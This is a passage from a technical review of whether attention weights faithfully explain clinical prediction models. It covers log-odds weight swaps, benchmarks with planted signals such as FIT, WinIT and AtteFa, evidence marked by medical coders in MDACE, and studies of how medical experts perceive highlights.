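A word with a small attention weight can therefore affect the prediction more than one with a large weight, as potassium did in the earlier example of mixed hidden states.

A hospital that wants readable attention weights might lose little accuracy by encoding each word separately. Mohammadi and colleagues found that such an encoder with attention scored within two points of the LSTM with attention in every combination. *Predicting Clinical Events Based on Raw Text* found that averaged word vectors matched a pretrained transformer on full-length discharge summaries, though not on shorter portions. But a model that ignores context represents "infection" identically in "wound infection" and "no sign of infection".

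### Weights borrowed from a linear model

The new experiment in the 2019 paper replaces the learned weights with weights from logistic regression. That model has one coefficient β for each word in the vocabulary, the amount by which the word changes the log-odds of the outcome. Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace took the absolute value of the coefficient at each position and applied softmax:

aₜ = softmax(|β of the word at position t|)

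A word that doubles the odds and one that halves them therefore get the same weight. All occurrences of a word within a note also get the same weight, regardless of context.

In one version, they trained the LSTM with ordinary attention and replaced the attention weights with these log-odds weights only at test time. In the other, they used the log-odds weights throughout training, so the encoder and the last layer could adapt to them.

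| Task | Learned weights | Swapped at test time | Used throughout training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Death within a year | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 25 conditions | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Hip complications | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Knee complications | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Replacing the learned attention weights with log-odds weights at test time lowered AUROC by at most five points, and training with the log-odds weights lowered it by at most one. The gains on the surgical tasks could be due to chance. AUPRC sometimes fell further, dropping from 0.58 to 0.48 for the 25 conditions after the test-time swap. Yet the log-odds weights often differed considerably from the learned ones. For one MIMIC note, the model's output was 0.798 with the learned weights and 0.800 with the log-odds weights.

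So an LSTM can predict about as well without learning where to attend, which supports Jain and Wallace's argument against reading heat maps as reasons. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to searching for new weights one text at a time. The version trained with log-odds weights partly meets that objection because it is a complete model that uses the same rule to weight every patient's notes.

However, the paper has no run with equal weights, so its results can't separate the value of the linear model's choice of words from the value of pooling. This matters because log-odds weights are close to equal unless some coefficients are very large. In a note of 3,900 words, a word with a coefficient of 2, which multiplies the odds by 7.4, gets a weight of only about 0.002 if the other coefficients are near zero.

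The weights taken from logistic regression also don't explain the LSTM. A coefficient has a clear meaning in logistic regression because it multiplies the count of one word, but in the LSTM it multiplies a hidden state that contains information from other words.

### Useful selection and faithful explanation

Attention can suppress irrelevant input well and still explain individual predictions poorly. If a note has 3,900 words, of which 100 are relevant and carry much the same information, plain averaging gives those 100 words 2.6% of the weight together. If attention gave them 90%, the summary would mostly reflect the relevant words, and predictions would improve across the test set.

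A heat map, however, also shows how that 90% is divided among the 100 words. One model might put nearly all of it on the first 50 and another on the last 50, and both would compute almost the same summary. Training shifts weight towards the relevant words because that reduces errors, but the errors hardly depend on how the weight is divided among those words. A higher AUROC is therefore evidence that the model selects useful words, but not that the brightest words in one patient's notes were the ones that mattered.

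For each discharge summary in the anaemia task, Mohankumar and colleagues extracted a short set of words from which the LSTM could still predict almost as accurately. These sets averaged 19% of the words and received 61% of the attention. For diabetes, the sets averaged 46% of the words and received 74% of the attention. Attention clearly favoured these words, but in the anaemia task 39% of it went to words that could be removed with little loss of accuracy.

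Recent work sometimes uses a test of average performance to support a claim about explanation. *CVTA* (2026), which forecasts irregularly timed measurements, sets the three largest attention weights to zero, measures the average change in squared error, and concludes that the weights are faithful. A rise in error shows that using those variables improved the forecasts overall, but not which variables drove one patient's forecast. The average change can also hide a variable's influence, because removing the variable might improve some forecasts and worsen others by the same amount.

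Developers can also let attention select the relevant events and use another method to explain the prediction. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) describes a system that processes notes with a transformer but explains its predictions with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients at steps between a neutral input and the actual note. The resulting scores can be positive or negative, so unlike attention weights, they can distinguish phrases that raise the predicted risk of death, such as "poor prognosis", from those that lower it, such as "transfer to step-down".

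### Repetitive notes as an alternative explanation

A defender of attention could reply that the weights are interchangeable because many words in a note carry the same information, as the three mentions of diabetes do in the earlier example. Each heat map would then show real evidence.

Clinical notes are repetitive. *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text* (2021) put the redundancy of some notes at 97–98%. In *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) built software that deletes template text and keeps only the first copy of repeated passages. It removed 47% of the text from the records of 1,000 Stanford patients. For predicting readmission, the AUROC hardly changed when the software removed 30% of the text at Stanford (0.802 to 0.803) and 12% in MIMIC-III (0.712 to 0.708). But *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text* points out that repetition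 can indicate a continuing condition, so a fifth mention may give a model information that the first did not.

One result in the 2019 paper favours this reply. Shuffling the attention weights, or choosing weights as different as possible from the originals, left most predictions unchanged with every encoder, including the one that processes each word separately. Hidden states in that encoder can't share information, so the predictions must have stayed the same either because different words carry similar evidence or because the notes contain little evidence.

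But repetition can't explain the gradient results, because both encoders received the same notes and the agreement was 0.24 to 0.49 with one and 0.55 to 0.89 with the other. It also can't fully explain the shuffling results with LSTMs. When Mohankumar and colleagues trained an LSTM to keep its hidden states different from one another, shuffling the attention weights changed its predictions far more than those of an ordinary LSTM on the same texts, so some of the interchangeability comes from the encoder. Retraining the 2019 models on notes without the copied passages and shuffling the weights again would help show how much comes from the notes.

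## Tests on artificial data where the deciding observation is known

With artificial data, the experimenter writes the rule that sets each label and can score an explanation against it. This isn't possible with real notes, because nobody knows which words a prediction should depend on.

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2020) used such data in *What went wrong and when?* to score eight explanation methods, including RETAIN, the model that computes a contribution for each code in each visit. Their data are series of measurements instead of medical codes, so an observation is the value of one variable at one time step.

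### Three datasets with planted answers

The spike dataset has three time series. In each, a value depends on the series' own past values, a steady trend and some noise, and sudden spikes occur at random. The label is 0 until the first spike in one particular series and 1 from then on, and spikes in the other two series have no effect. The deciding observation is the value of that particular series at its first spike.

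In the state dataset, a hidden state switches between two values, and three variables follow a different distribution in each state. One variable determines the probability of a positive label in the first state, and another does so in the second. The model's input includes the variables but not the state. For each switch, Tonekaboni and colleagues count only the observation of the newly relevant variable at the step where the state changes as correct.

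The switch-feature dataset uses the same idea, but its variables are random curves drawn from Gaussian processes whose properties change with the state.

### The FIT score

Tonekaboni and colleagues' own method, FIT (Feature Importance in Time), measures how much of a change in the prediction a single new observation accounts for. For variable i at time t,

FIT(i, t) = KL(pₜ, pₜ₋₁) − KL(pₜ, qᵢ)

Here pₜ is the model's prediction from everything up to time t, pₜ₋₁ is its prediction from the earlier values only, and qᵢ is its prediction from the earlier values plus the new value of variable i.

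Suppose an hour's new measurements raise a patient's predicted risk of death from 10% to 60%. The first term is then 0.75. If the new blood pressure alone would have raised the risk to 55%, the second term is only 0.005, and blood pressure scores about 0.75. If the new heart rate alone would have raised the risk to 12%, the second term is 0.65, and heart rate scores 0.10.

To calculate qᵢ, the software fills in the other new values by drawing them repeatedly from a second network, trained to generate plausible values for this patient, and then averages the predictions. This makes the model less likely to receive an impossible history. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) sets out conditions for a sound explanation of a time series model. It places FIT among the existing methods closest to meeting them, partly because the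 replacement values are realistic.

### RETAIN did worst on the easiest dataset

In the table, AUROC and AUPRC measure how well each explanation ranks the observations, not how well a model predicts. Occlusion replaces an observation with a random value and measures how much the prediction changes.

| Method | Spike, AUROC | Spike, AUPRC | State, AUROC | Switch-feature, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
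| FIT | 0.968 | 0.866 | 0.798 | 0.720 |
| Occlusion | 0.943 | 0.894 | 0.538 | 0.509 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.926 | 0.671 | 0.565 | 0.545 |
| LIME | 0.926 | 0.010 | 0.482 | 0.529 |
| RETAIN | 0.249 | 0.001 | 0.510 | 0.521 |

LIME's two scores on the spike data show that AUROC can make an explanation look better than it is when very few observations are correct. If a record has 240 observations and an explanation ranks the only correct one 18th, its AUROC is 0.93, but a doctor who looks only at the top five won't see the correct one.

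On the two harder datasets, every method except FIT scored between 0.48 and 0.59, and guessing would score 0.5. RETAIN did slightly better than LIME on the state data and slightly better than occlusion on the switch-feature data. The evidence that RETAIN's weights are worse explanations than the usual alternatives therefore comes from the spike data alone.

### What a score of 0.249 can mean

The other seven methods explain the same trained recurrent network. RETAIN is itself a predictor, so it needs its own training, and its weights describe only its own predictions. Its score therefore depends both on whether it learned the rule and on whether its weights show which observations it used. If RETAIN didn't learn to detect the spike, its weights could describe its predictions perfectly and still miss the correct observation.

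In *What went wrong and when?*, Tonekaboni and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.99 for the recurrent network's predictions on the spike data, but none for RETAIN. RETAIN's row in their table has a footnote number, but two reviewers pointed out that the footnote was missing, and it is also missing from the published version.

RETAIN scored well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which means it tended to rank the deciding spike below most other observations, at about 180th out of 240. Reversing the ranking would give a score of 0.751. The result varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.168, but something seems to have lowered the spike's rank.

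One possible cause is that the scoring kept the signs of RETAIN's contributions, so an observation that strongly lowered the output would rank last despite its importance. Another is that the spike acted through the weights on other time steps, an effect that RETAIN's contribution formula leaves out. In that case RETAIN could predict perfectly and still give a wrong explanation, which is the failure the test is meant to detect. Distinguishing these cases would require RETAIN's accuracy and the results of applying occlusion or integrated gradients to RETAIN itself.

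In a second test on the same data, Tonekaboni and colleagues overwrote the observations that each method ranked highest and measured how far the model's AUROC fell. It fell by 0.323 for FIT and 0.001 for RETAIN. This doesn't settle the matter, whichever model they used to test RETAIN's ranking. If they used the recurrent network, they tested the ranking on a model other than the one it describes. If they used RETAIN itself, the small fall could mean that RETAIN had little accuracy to lose.

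### The correct answer is also a choice

On the state data, Tonekaboni and colleagues noticed that attention and gradient methods could find the relevant variable but kept highlighting it while the state lasted. They counted this as an error because they wanted the methods to highlight only the moment of change. But the relevant variable influences the label at every step, so one could equally count highlighting it at every step as correct.

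Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, did so on a similar dataset with two states and 200 time steps. Integrated gradients, which had scored 0.565 under the narrower definition, reached an AUROC of 0.91. Their own method, Dynamask, which searches for a small set of observations that preserves the prediction, reached 0.93. No other method scored above 0.85.

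RETAIN remained weak, with a precision of 0.42 averaged over all cut-offs for what counts as important. Random choice would give about 0.33, because one observation in three is correct. FIT did little better, at 0.44. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) closely followed the same procedure but reported a precision of 0.645 for RETAIN. RETAIN's recall, the share of correct observations found, was 0.334, compared with 0.51 in 2021. These differences suggest that RETAIN's results depend heavily on how researchers train it and extract its importance scores.

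Even the broader definition describes how the data were generated, which may differ from how the model makes its predictions. The network is not given the hidden state, so it has to infer from the variables which one currently matters. Values of the "irrelevant" variables and values from earlier steps can help with that. A faithful explanation would include them, but the scoring would penalise it for doing so. This is less of a problem with the spike data, because the network needs only one series.

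FIT can also overlook an observation that affects the prediction. One example in the reviews of the 2020 paper is a model whose prediction changes only if a variable is 1 at two consecutive steps. FIT assigns all the importance to the second step, because that is when the prediction changes. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, tested a related case by making the label change two steps after the spike instead of immediately.

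| Method | Spike, AUPRC | Delayed spike, AUPRC | Delayed spike, average rank of the correct observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 | 168 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 | 3 |
| Dynamask | 0.503 | 0.502 | 1.1 |
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.0 |

WinIT, Leung and colleagues' method, extends the idea behind FIT by adding up an observation's effects on predictions over the next several steps, which lets it count delayed effects. Such delays are common in medicine, where a drug may take days to change a blood value. FIT's high scores in 2020 came from data in which the deciding observation always had an immediate effect.

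Leung and colleagues did not include RETAIN, but their figures are another reason not to rely on a single result. On the spike data, occlusion had an AUPRC of 0.894 in the original study and 0.187 (standard deviation 0.332) in theirs. In each of these studies, the researchers' own new method ranked first or close to first.

### Intensive-care data

Tonekaboni and colleagues also tested the methods on MIMIC-III, where the deciding observations are unknown. One network predicted death within 48 hours from 8 vital signs, 20 laboratory measurements and basic facts about the patient. Another used the same data to predict treatments such as ventilation. The table shows how much the AUROC fell when the researchers removed the observations that each method ranked highest, either the top 5% across all patients or the top 50 for each patient. The top-50 test used only patients whose predictions changed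 greatly during the stay.

| Method | Death, top 5% | Death, top 50 | Treatment, top 5% | Treatment, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.046 | 0.133 | 0.024 | 0.050 |
| Occlusion | 0.028 | 0.095 | 0.022 | 0.058 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| LIME | 0.028 | 0.087 | 0.028 | 0.064 |
| RETAIN | 0.020 | 0.032 | not tested | not tested |

RETAIN's ranking had the least effect on predictions of death, though the standard deviations of 0.014 and 0.019 are large compared with its scores. FIT's ranking had the greatest effect on predictions of death but not on predictions of treatment, where it beat only one of the six other methods in the top-50 test.

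These results depend on how observations are removed. Because neighbouring measurements carry much the same information, Tonekaboni and colleagues overwrote the chosen value and all later values of the same variable. In a 48-hour record, this overwrites 47 values if the chosen observation is at hour 2, but only 3 if it is at hour 46. Leung and colleagues point out that this favours methods that pick early observations, whereas integrated gradients tends to pick recent ones. When Leung and colleagues stopped overwriting as soon as the variable had changed substantially, the ranking of gradient methods and removal methods changed, although WinIT still ranked first.

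### AtteFa: planted words and two encoders

RETAIN, the only attention model in the 2020 comparison, has an unusual design. *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?* (Amini and Kosseim, 2022) used artificial texts to study ordinary attention pooling over two encoders: a bidirectional LSTM and a network that processes each word separately.

Each text has 50 to 100 words and a positive or negative label. A chosen number of words express the right sentiment, and every other word is "something". For each trained model, Amini and Kosseim train an adversary, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did, to make the same predictions with attention weights as different as possible. Their score, AtteFa, is

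AtteFa = average difference in predicted probability / average distance between the weights

with a maximum of 1. They measure the distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as a share of its largest possible value. If very different weights give the same predictions, the score is near 0.

With one informative word and an LSTM, the adversary moved its attention weights the maximum distance and changed the predictions by only 0.03 on average, so AtteFa was 0.03. With separate words, the weights moved 0.57 of the maximum distance and the predictions changed by 0.46, so AtteFa was 0.82. The table shows averages over nine runs.

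| Texts | LSTM | Separate words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 informative word | 0.030 | 0.82 |
| 2 informative words | 0.033 | 0.51 |
| 10 informative words | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 25% informative | 0.001 | 0.27 |
| All informative | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Discharge summaries, diabetes | 0.037 | 0.29 |
| Discharge summaries, anaemia | 0.116 | 0.19 |

The first row is the clearest evidence so far that a model with an encoder can put its attention weights on words that don't determine the label. Only one word in each text is relevant to the label, so repetition of the same information in other words can't explain the result. The adversary's LSTM must have copied information from that word to the positions of filler words and read it from there. The adversary still reached an F1 score of 0.947, compared with 0.974 for the original model.

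The scores in the right-hand column are harder to interpret. With one to ten informative words, the adversary failed completely in every run and gave the same answer for all texts. Half of those answers were wrong, so the average difference in probability was close to 0.5. AtteFa can hardly rise above 0.5 once the weights have moved as far as they can, so a score of 0.50 doesn't mean that the weights were half faithful. The single-word texts score higher mainly because their weights could not move as far. The score of 0.27 for texts with 25% informative words is an average over nine runs. The adversary kept perfect accuracy with very different weights in four of them and failed in the other five.

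When every word is informative, the score is zero even without mixing, although any heat map would then highlight real evidence. Amini and Kosseim suggest that scores are low on real texts because many words are informative. This is plausible for anaemia, where the adversary with separate words kept an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the original and 0.77 for always predicting "chronic". For diabetes, the adversary's F1 score fell to 0.13. Its AtteFa was low partly because most summaries are negative, so a model that nearly always predicts "no" still agrees with the original most of the time.

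Like the 2019 adversaries, AtteFa doesn't test whether the original model gave its attention weight to informative words. One could check this directly in the artificial texts by adding up the weight that the original model gave to the informative word, but Amini and Kosseim don't report this total.

### Newer planted signals

Benchmarks since 2025 use more varied signals. *Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention* (2025) builds eight datasets to test an attention-based forecasting model. The experimenter chooses which variables matter and how long they take to act, so the tests include the delayed effects that FIT could not handle. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) uses three datasets with planted signals to score explanations of a standard transformer, which brings such tests closer to current models. *xaitimesynth* (2026) is a software package that generates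 series with planted signals and records where they are, so researchers don't have to build their own data for each study.

*Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) compares an attention-based forecaster, the Temporal Fusion Transformer, with occlusion, integrated gradients and a random ranking. Each example has four variables over 96 time steps, from which the model forecasts the next 24. The scoring removes no inputs, so the method of removal can't affect it, but the experimenter still has to choose what counts as correct. In this benchmark, the correct answer excludes the series' regular 24-step cycle, although that cycle continues into the forecast period.

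These benchmarks use regularly spaced measurements. A test that better resembles coded patient records would insert a deciding diagnosis into realistic histories, with copied entries and long gaps around it. It would measure both how well each model predicts and how it distributes its attention weights across the entries.

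## Medical coding: attention compared with the evidence people mark

Artificial data have a known answer but don't look much like real notes. In medical coding, the notes are real and the answer is partly known, because professional coders have marked the words that justify each code in a few hundred patients' records. Comparing a heat map with these marks tests whether it is plausible to people, but not whether it is faithful to how the model chose the code.

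### A separate set of weights for each code

When a patient leaves hospital, a coder reads the discharge summary and assigns ICD codes for billing and statistics. The woman in the earlier table would get codes for heart failure, diabetes and low potassium after her stay in November 2022. The 2019 diabetes task covered only one such code. The full task on MIMIC-III has 8,921 codes, with about 16 assigned to each summary.

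Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, gave each code its own attention weights, because the words that justify a diabetes code differ from those that justify one for a broken hip. Their encoder is a convolutional network, which computes each hidden state from ten neighbouring words. Each code has a learned vector u, and its weight at position i is

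aᵢ = softmax(u · hᵢ)

For each code, a small classifier turns the weighted sum of the hidden states into a probability. One summary therefore has thousands of possible heat maps, one per code.

The model reached an F1 score of 0.54, compared with 0.42 for max pooling over the same kind of encoder. Separate weights seem to help mainly when there are many codes. On the 50 most common codes, max pooling scored slightly higher (0.625 against 0.614).

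For 100 predicted codes, Mullenbach and colleagues asked a physician whether the four-word passage that the model weighted most, shown with five words on either side, adequately explained the code. The physician also judged passages from three other methods, without knowing which method had produced each one.

| How the passage was chosen | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 46 | 22 |
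| Similarity to the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression coefficients | 41 | 18 |
| Max pooling | 36 | 13 |

The second method doesn't use the model. It searches the summary for words like those in the code's description, so it would pick the same passage whatever the model had relied on. The physician rated its passages about as highly as those from attention. The method had an advantage because Mullenbach and colleagues left out cases where the summary and the description had no words in common, about 12% of the total. Even so, the result shows that a good rating is weak evidence of faithfulness. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) later noted that the dispute over attention as explanation extends to this model.

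### Evidence marked by professional coders

Physician ratings are slow to collect and must be repeated for every new model. In *MDACE*, Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) created a reusable set of marked records. Professional coders worked through 302 inpatient records from MIMIC-III and highlighted the text that supported each code, producing 3,934 passages averaging about two words. A second team marked the evidence for doctors' fee codes in 52 records. *Code Like Humans* (2025), which presents a coding system built from several language-model agents, still describes MDACE as one of the very few public resources of this kind for long clinical notes.

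Coders normally stop once they have enough evidence for a code, and Cheng and colleagues let the inpatient team work this way. If a summary mentions high blood pressure three times, the coder may mark only the first mention. A model that highlights only the third then scores zero, although that mention is equally good evidence.

Coders also disagree with each other. When two inpatient coders independently marked the same three records, their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, partly because they marked the same evidence in different places. Agreement rose to 0.97 after they reviewed each other's work and a supervisor settled the remaining disagreements. A single coder would therefore fall well short of a perfect score against these marks.

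Cheng and colleagues used token-level F1 to measure how closely attention matched the evidence people had marked. The 2018 model's F1 averaged 21.4% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points because one run scored far higher than the others. A newer convolutional model reached 36.2%, or 47.7% when a matching word counted anywhere in the summary.

They also trained the newer model's attention weights on the marked evidence by adding the KL divergence between the two to the training objective. This raised the F1 to 43.0%, but each new version of the code system would need its own marked records.

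### Fifty trained models

Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, wanted to match that result without marked evidence. Their model has a transformer encoder, pretrained on medical articles and clinical notes, followed by a separate set of attention weights for each code. They trained it in five ways:

- on the codes alone;
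- on the codes and the marked evidence, as Cheng and colleagues had done;
- with a penalty on large gradients, so that small changes to the input matter less;
- with noise added to the word vectors, chosen to cause as much error as possible;
- with about 90% of the input masked, so that the model learns to manage with few tokens.

The last three training methods are meant to stop the model from relying on irrelevant words. Edin and colleagues trained ten models with each method, changing only the random seed, and tested them on 61 summaries from MDACE. Models trained with all five methods predicted the codes about equally well.

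Attention and gradients both often ranked uninformative tokens highly, but rarely the same ones. Edin and colleagues therefore multiplied the two:

score of token t = aₜ × ‖xₜ ⊙ gₜ‖

Here xₜ is the token's input vector, gₜ is the gradient of the code's output with respect to that vector, and the bars stand for the length of the result. If a comma has an attention weight of 0.30 and a gradient score of 0.1, while "endocarditis" has 0.20 and 1.0, attention alone ranks the comma first. Multiplying the two values gives 0.03 for the comma and 0.20 for "endocarditis", which reverses the order. The table gives the average F1 in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

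| Training | Attention | Gradient × input | Attention × gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes alone | 36.6 (5.3) | 31.6 (1.2) | 41.5 (3.2) |
| Codes and marked evidence | 42.2 (3.7) | 32.0 (1.4) | 43.0 (1.9) |
| Penalty on gradients | 37.7 (5.9) | 33.0 (0.7) | 41.2 (4.0) |
| Added noise | 35.4 (8.3) | 31.4 (1.4) | 39.3 (7.1) |
| Masked input | 37.0 (5.5) | 33.1 (1.4) | 41.9 (3.4) |

When the model was trained on codes alone, attention multiplied by the gradients matched the marked evidence almost as well as attention from the version trained on that evidence. The three methods for reducing the influence of irrelevant words made little difference to attention, and the changes are well within the variation between runs.

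Training on marked evidence improved attention by 5.6 points but gradients by only 0.4. If the model had learned to rely on the words that coders use, both should have improved noticeably. Edin and colleagues suspect that this training mainly improves the attention weights and leaves the model's reasoning largely unchanged.

The researchers tested methods that repeatedly alter the input on only one trained model, because LIME and the related KernelSHAP took about 45 minutes per summary on a powerful processor. On that model, attention scored 38.3%, LIME 36.1%, masking one token at a time 32.9%, and KernelSHAP 21.5%. Attention's score varies by about five points from run to run, so this comparison can't establish whether attention or LIME is better.

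### Faithfulness in the same models

Edin and colleagues measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency for up to 100 top-ranked tokens. They masked tokens instead of deleting them and averaged the share of the predicted probability lost. These results are for the models trained on codes alone.

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Cases with no highlight |
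|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.82 | 0.29 | 21.1% |
| Gradient × input | 0.75 | 0.17 | 9.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.19 | 5.2% |
| Attention × gradient × input | 0.86 | 0.22 | 3.0% |
| Attention rollout | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0% |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.92 | 64.7% |

Attention is far better than chance. Masking its top tokens hurts the prediction more than masking the top tokens chosen by gradients, but keeping only its top tokens preserves less of the prediction than keeping only theirs. So attention finds many of the tokens that matter but ranks some others too low. The product does better than attention on both measures. The last column counts cases where no token scored high enough to highlight. With attention, this happened for one code in five.

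Attention's sufficiency was worse after training on marked evidence, at 0.42 against 0.29. Such scores are unreliable for comparing different models, so we can't conclude from this that the training made the weights more plausible but less faithful. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the problem with two models that each compute a weighted sum of four inputs. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model, and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. The correct explanation of each model is known exactly, yet comprehensiveness, averaged over all four removals, is 0.75 for the first and 0.90 for the second, only because the second depends on fewer inputs. Comparing rankings for the same model, as in the table, avoids this problem.

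### Weight on punctuation

Edin and colleagues often found punctuation and fragments left over from tokenization among the tokens that attention ranked highly. Tokens with no letters or digits made up 32.2% of the summaries but only 5.8% of the marked evidence.

How often this happened depended on the training run. Among the ten models trained on codes alone, those with more tokens of this kind in their top five had less overlap with the marked evidence, with a correlation of about −0.89. With only ten runs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.6 to −0.97. Some of it comes from how overlap is measured, because the coders rarely marked punctuation, so a comma in the top five nearly always counts as a mistake.

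The correlation with comprehensiveness, about −0.86, is more revealing because that measure does not favour words over punctuation. If a model relied on punctuation, masking it would lower the prediction as much as masking words does. For gradients, the same correlation was zero.

Edin and colleagues hypothesise that the encoder stores information about the patient at uninformative positions, and that the last attention layer then reads it from there. This is the same mixing of information in hidden states as before, but in a transformer. The training objective doesn't penalise where the information ends up, so its location can change from run to run. That would also explain why scores varied so much more between runs for attention than for gradients.

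Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *Beyond Label Attention*, provide some direct support from a closely related model. For the code for an infected surgical wound, the model's attention highlighted the word "and". They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state down into a small number of features, each ideally with one meaning. At "and", they found a feature linked to wounds failing to heal.

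They then checked stop words, such as "and", that attention had highlighted for some code. In 91% of cases, that code was among the ten most strongly linked to one of the features active at the word. The figure was 37% for a random set of features and 61% for the hidden state's raw coordinates, so the test is easier to pass than the 91% suggests. Removing the features at all highlighted positions lowered the probability of the top code by 0.84 on average, which indicates that the hidden states there drive the prediction. But the autoencoder reconstructs the hidden states imperfectly, and these tests don't trace the information back to the words it came from.

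Another possible explanation for the highlighted punctuation is that, because the weights must sum to 1, the model puts excess weight on positions whose hidden states have little effect. To distinguish between the two explanations, one could replace only a highlighted comma's hidden state with one from a patient who doesn't have the disease. If the comma's position stores the evidence, the predicted probability should fall. In that case, masking the words "wound infection" elsewhere in the summary should also remove the information from the comma's hidden state, while masking the comma itself should change little.

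Another test would be to retrain the model with a penalty that keeps each hidden state close to its own token, as Tutek and Šnajder did with an LSTM. The weight on punctuation and the variation between runs should then shrink. Edin and colleagues suggest such training, though they prefer explanation methods that follow information through every layer. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, is meant to do this, but its overlap with the marked evidence was only 3.1%.

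A simpler remedy is to set the scores of punctuation tokens to zero. This raised attention's F1 from 36.5% to 40.2% and the product's from 41.5% to 42.4%. The heat map then looks better, but the evidence stored at those positions disappears from it instead of moving to the words it came from.

### Highlights from large language models

*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer set of marked evidence from 150 summaries in MIMIC-IV. Medical professionals marked about 36 passages per summary, including repeated mentions and drugs that support a diagnosis, compared with 14 per summary in MDACE.

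Three attention-based coding models had an F1 of only 3% to 5% on this set, whereas the large language model Gemini 2 Flash reached 30%. Much of attention's low score comes from how the test was set up. The researchers highlighted the 200 tokens with the largest weights, but the marked evidence for one code averages only about 13 tokens. Even a highlight that contained all 13 would have scored about 12%. In a separate test with 50 tokens and only the 50 most common codes, one of the models still reached only 9.5%.

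Gemini's task was also different. It received a code and searched the summary for supporting text, as the description-matching method had done in 2018. Its highlights can help someone check a code, but they don't explain why another model predicted it. Li and colleagues tested whether the attention highlights were faithful but did not test Gemini's.

### What medical experts make of the highlights

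Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, tested attention displays with five medical experts. Each expert sorted 200 medical research abstracts by type of study, such as randomised trial or systematic review. A transformer suggested the type, and the software showed each word's attention weight with a shaded background, darker lettering or a bar under the word, except in a control condition with plain text.

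The experts didn't find the highlights very helpful. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average ratings of the highlights reached at most about 3, while their average rating of the model's predicted probability was above 4 under every display. Ratings also varied with the form of the display. For systematic reviews, shading scored 2.58 and bars 1.75, although people can read the length of a bar more precisely than a shade of colour.

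Shading also had the lowest average mental demand, at 37 out of 100, compared with 46 for plain text and 49 for bars. Bars caused the most frustration (49, compared with 28 for plain text). With only five experts and standard deviations of around 25 points, these workload figures could easily change in another group. The model was right about 97% of the time, so the experts had little need for an explanation to catch its mistakes. The study measured how helpful the highlights seemed to the experts, not whether they worked faster or more accurately with them.

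Researchers working with patient records have often asked people to grade highlights, as Mullenbach and colleagues did. Li and colleagues describe two more examples from 2022. In one, Kim and colleagues had annotators rate the evidence for predicted codes as highly informative, informative or irrelevant. In the other, van Aken and colleagues examined by hand whether highlighted words and similar past patients helped with decisions. A more demanding experiment would mix some wrong codes into a model's suggestions and count how many of the wrong codes coders accept with and without highlights.

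### Why a convincing highlight can do harm

Edin and colleagues warn that a plausible but unfaithful highlight could persuade a coder to accept a wrong code, putting the patient at risk. According to *Normalized AOPC*, Kayser and colleagues showed in 2024 that incorrect explanations can lead physicians to a wrong diagnosis.

If the highlighted text reads "endocarditis", it supports the code whether or not the model used it. But a highlight can mislead the coder when the text fits a code without establishing it. Suppose a model suggests pneumonia only because the patient received a certain antibiotic, and the software highlights "shadow on left lung". The coder may accept the code, although the shadow was an old scar. A faithful highlight would have marked the antibiotic, and the coder would have seen that a drug alone doesn't justify the diagnosis.

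When a model is wrong for a bad reason, a faithful explanation should look unconvincing, which warns the reader of the error. Developers may remove this warning if they choose explanation methods that best match the evidence people mark. Measuring that match can't reveal the problem, because coders mark evidence only for the codes they assign, so a wrongly suggested code has no marked evidence to compare with.

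Doctors who read a forecast have less protection than coders, because they can't check it against the notes.

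## The 2026 comparison of explanation methods on hospital records

No passage in the record justifies a forecast of death or a long stay, so researchers usually compare explanations of these forecasts by testing them on the model itself. In March 2026, Fan and colleagues compared six explanation methods this way on data from MIMIC-IV. The best-performing method uses attention weights, but it also traces them through the model's layers and multiplies them by gradients, which an ordinary heat map doesn't do.

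### Why one layer's weights are not enough

Many transformers add a summary position to the sequence, and the classifier uses only that position's final vector. By the last layer, the vector at every position is a mixture of several events, so a doctor shown the summary position's weights in that layer could not read each one as the weight of a single event.

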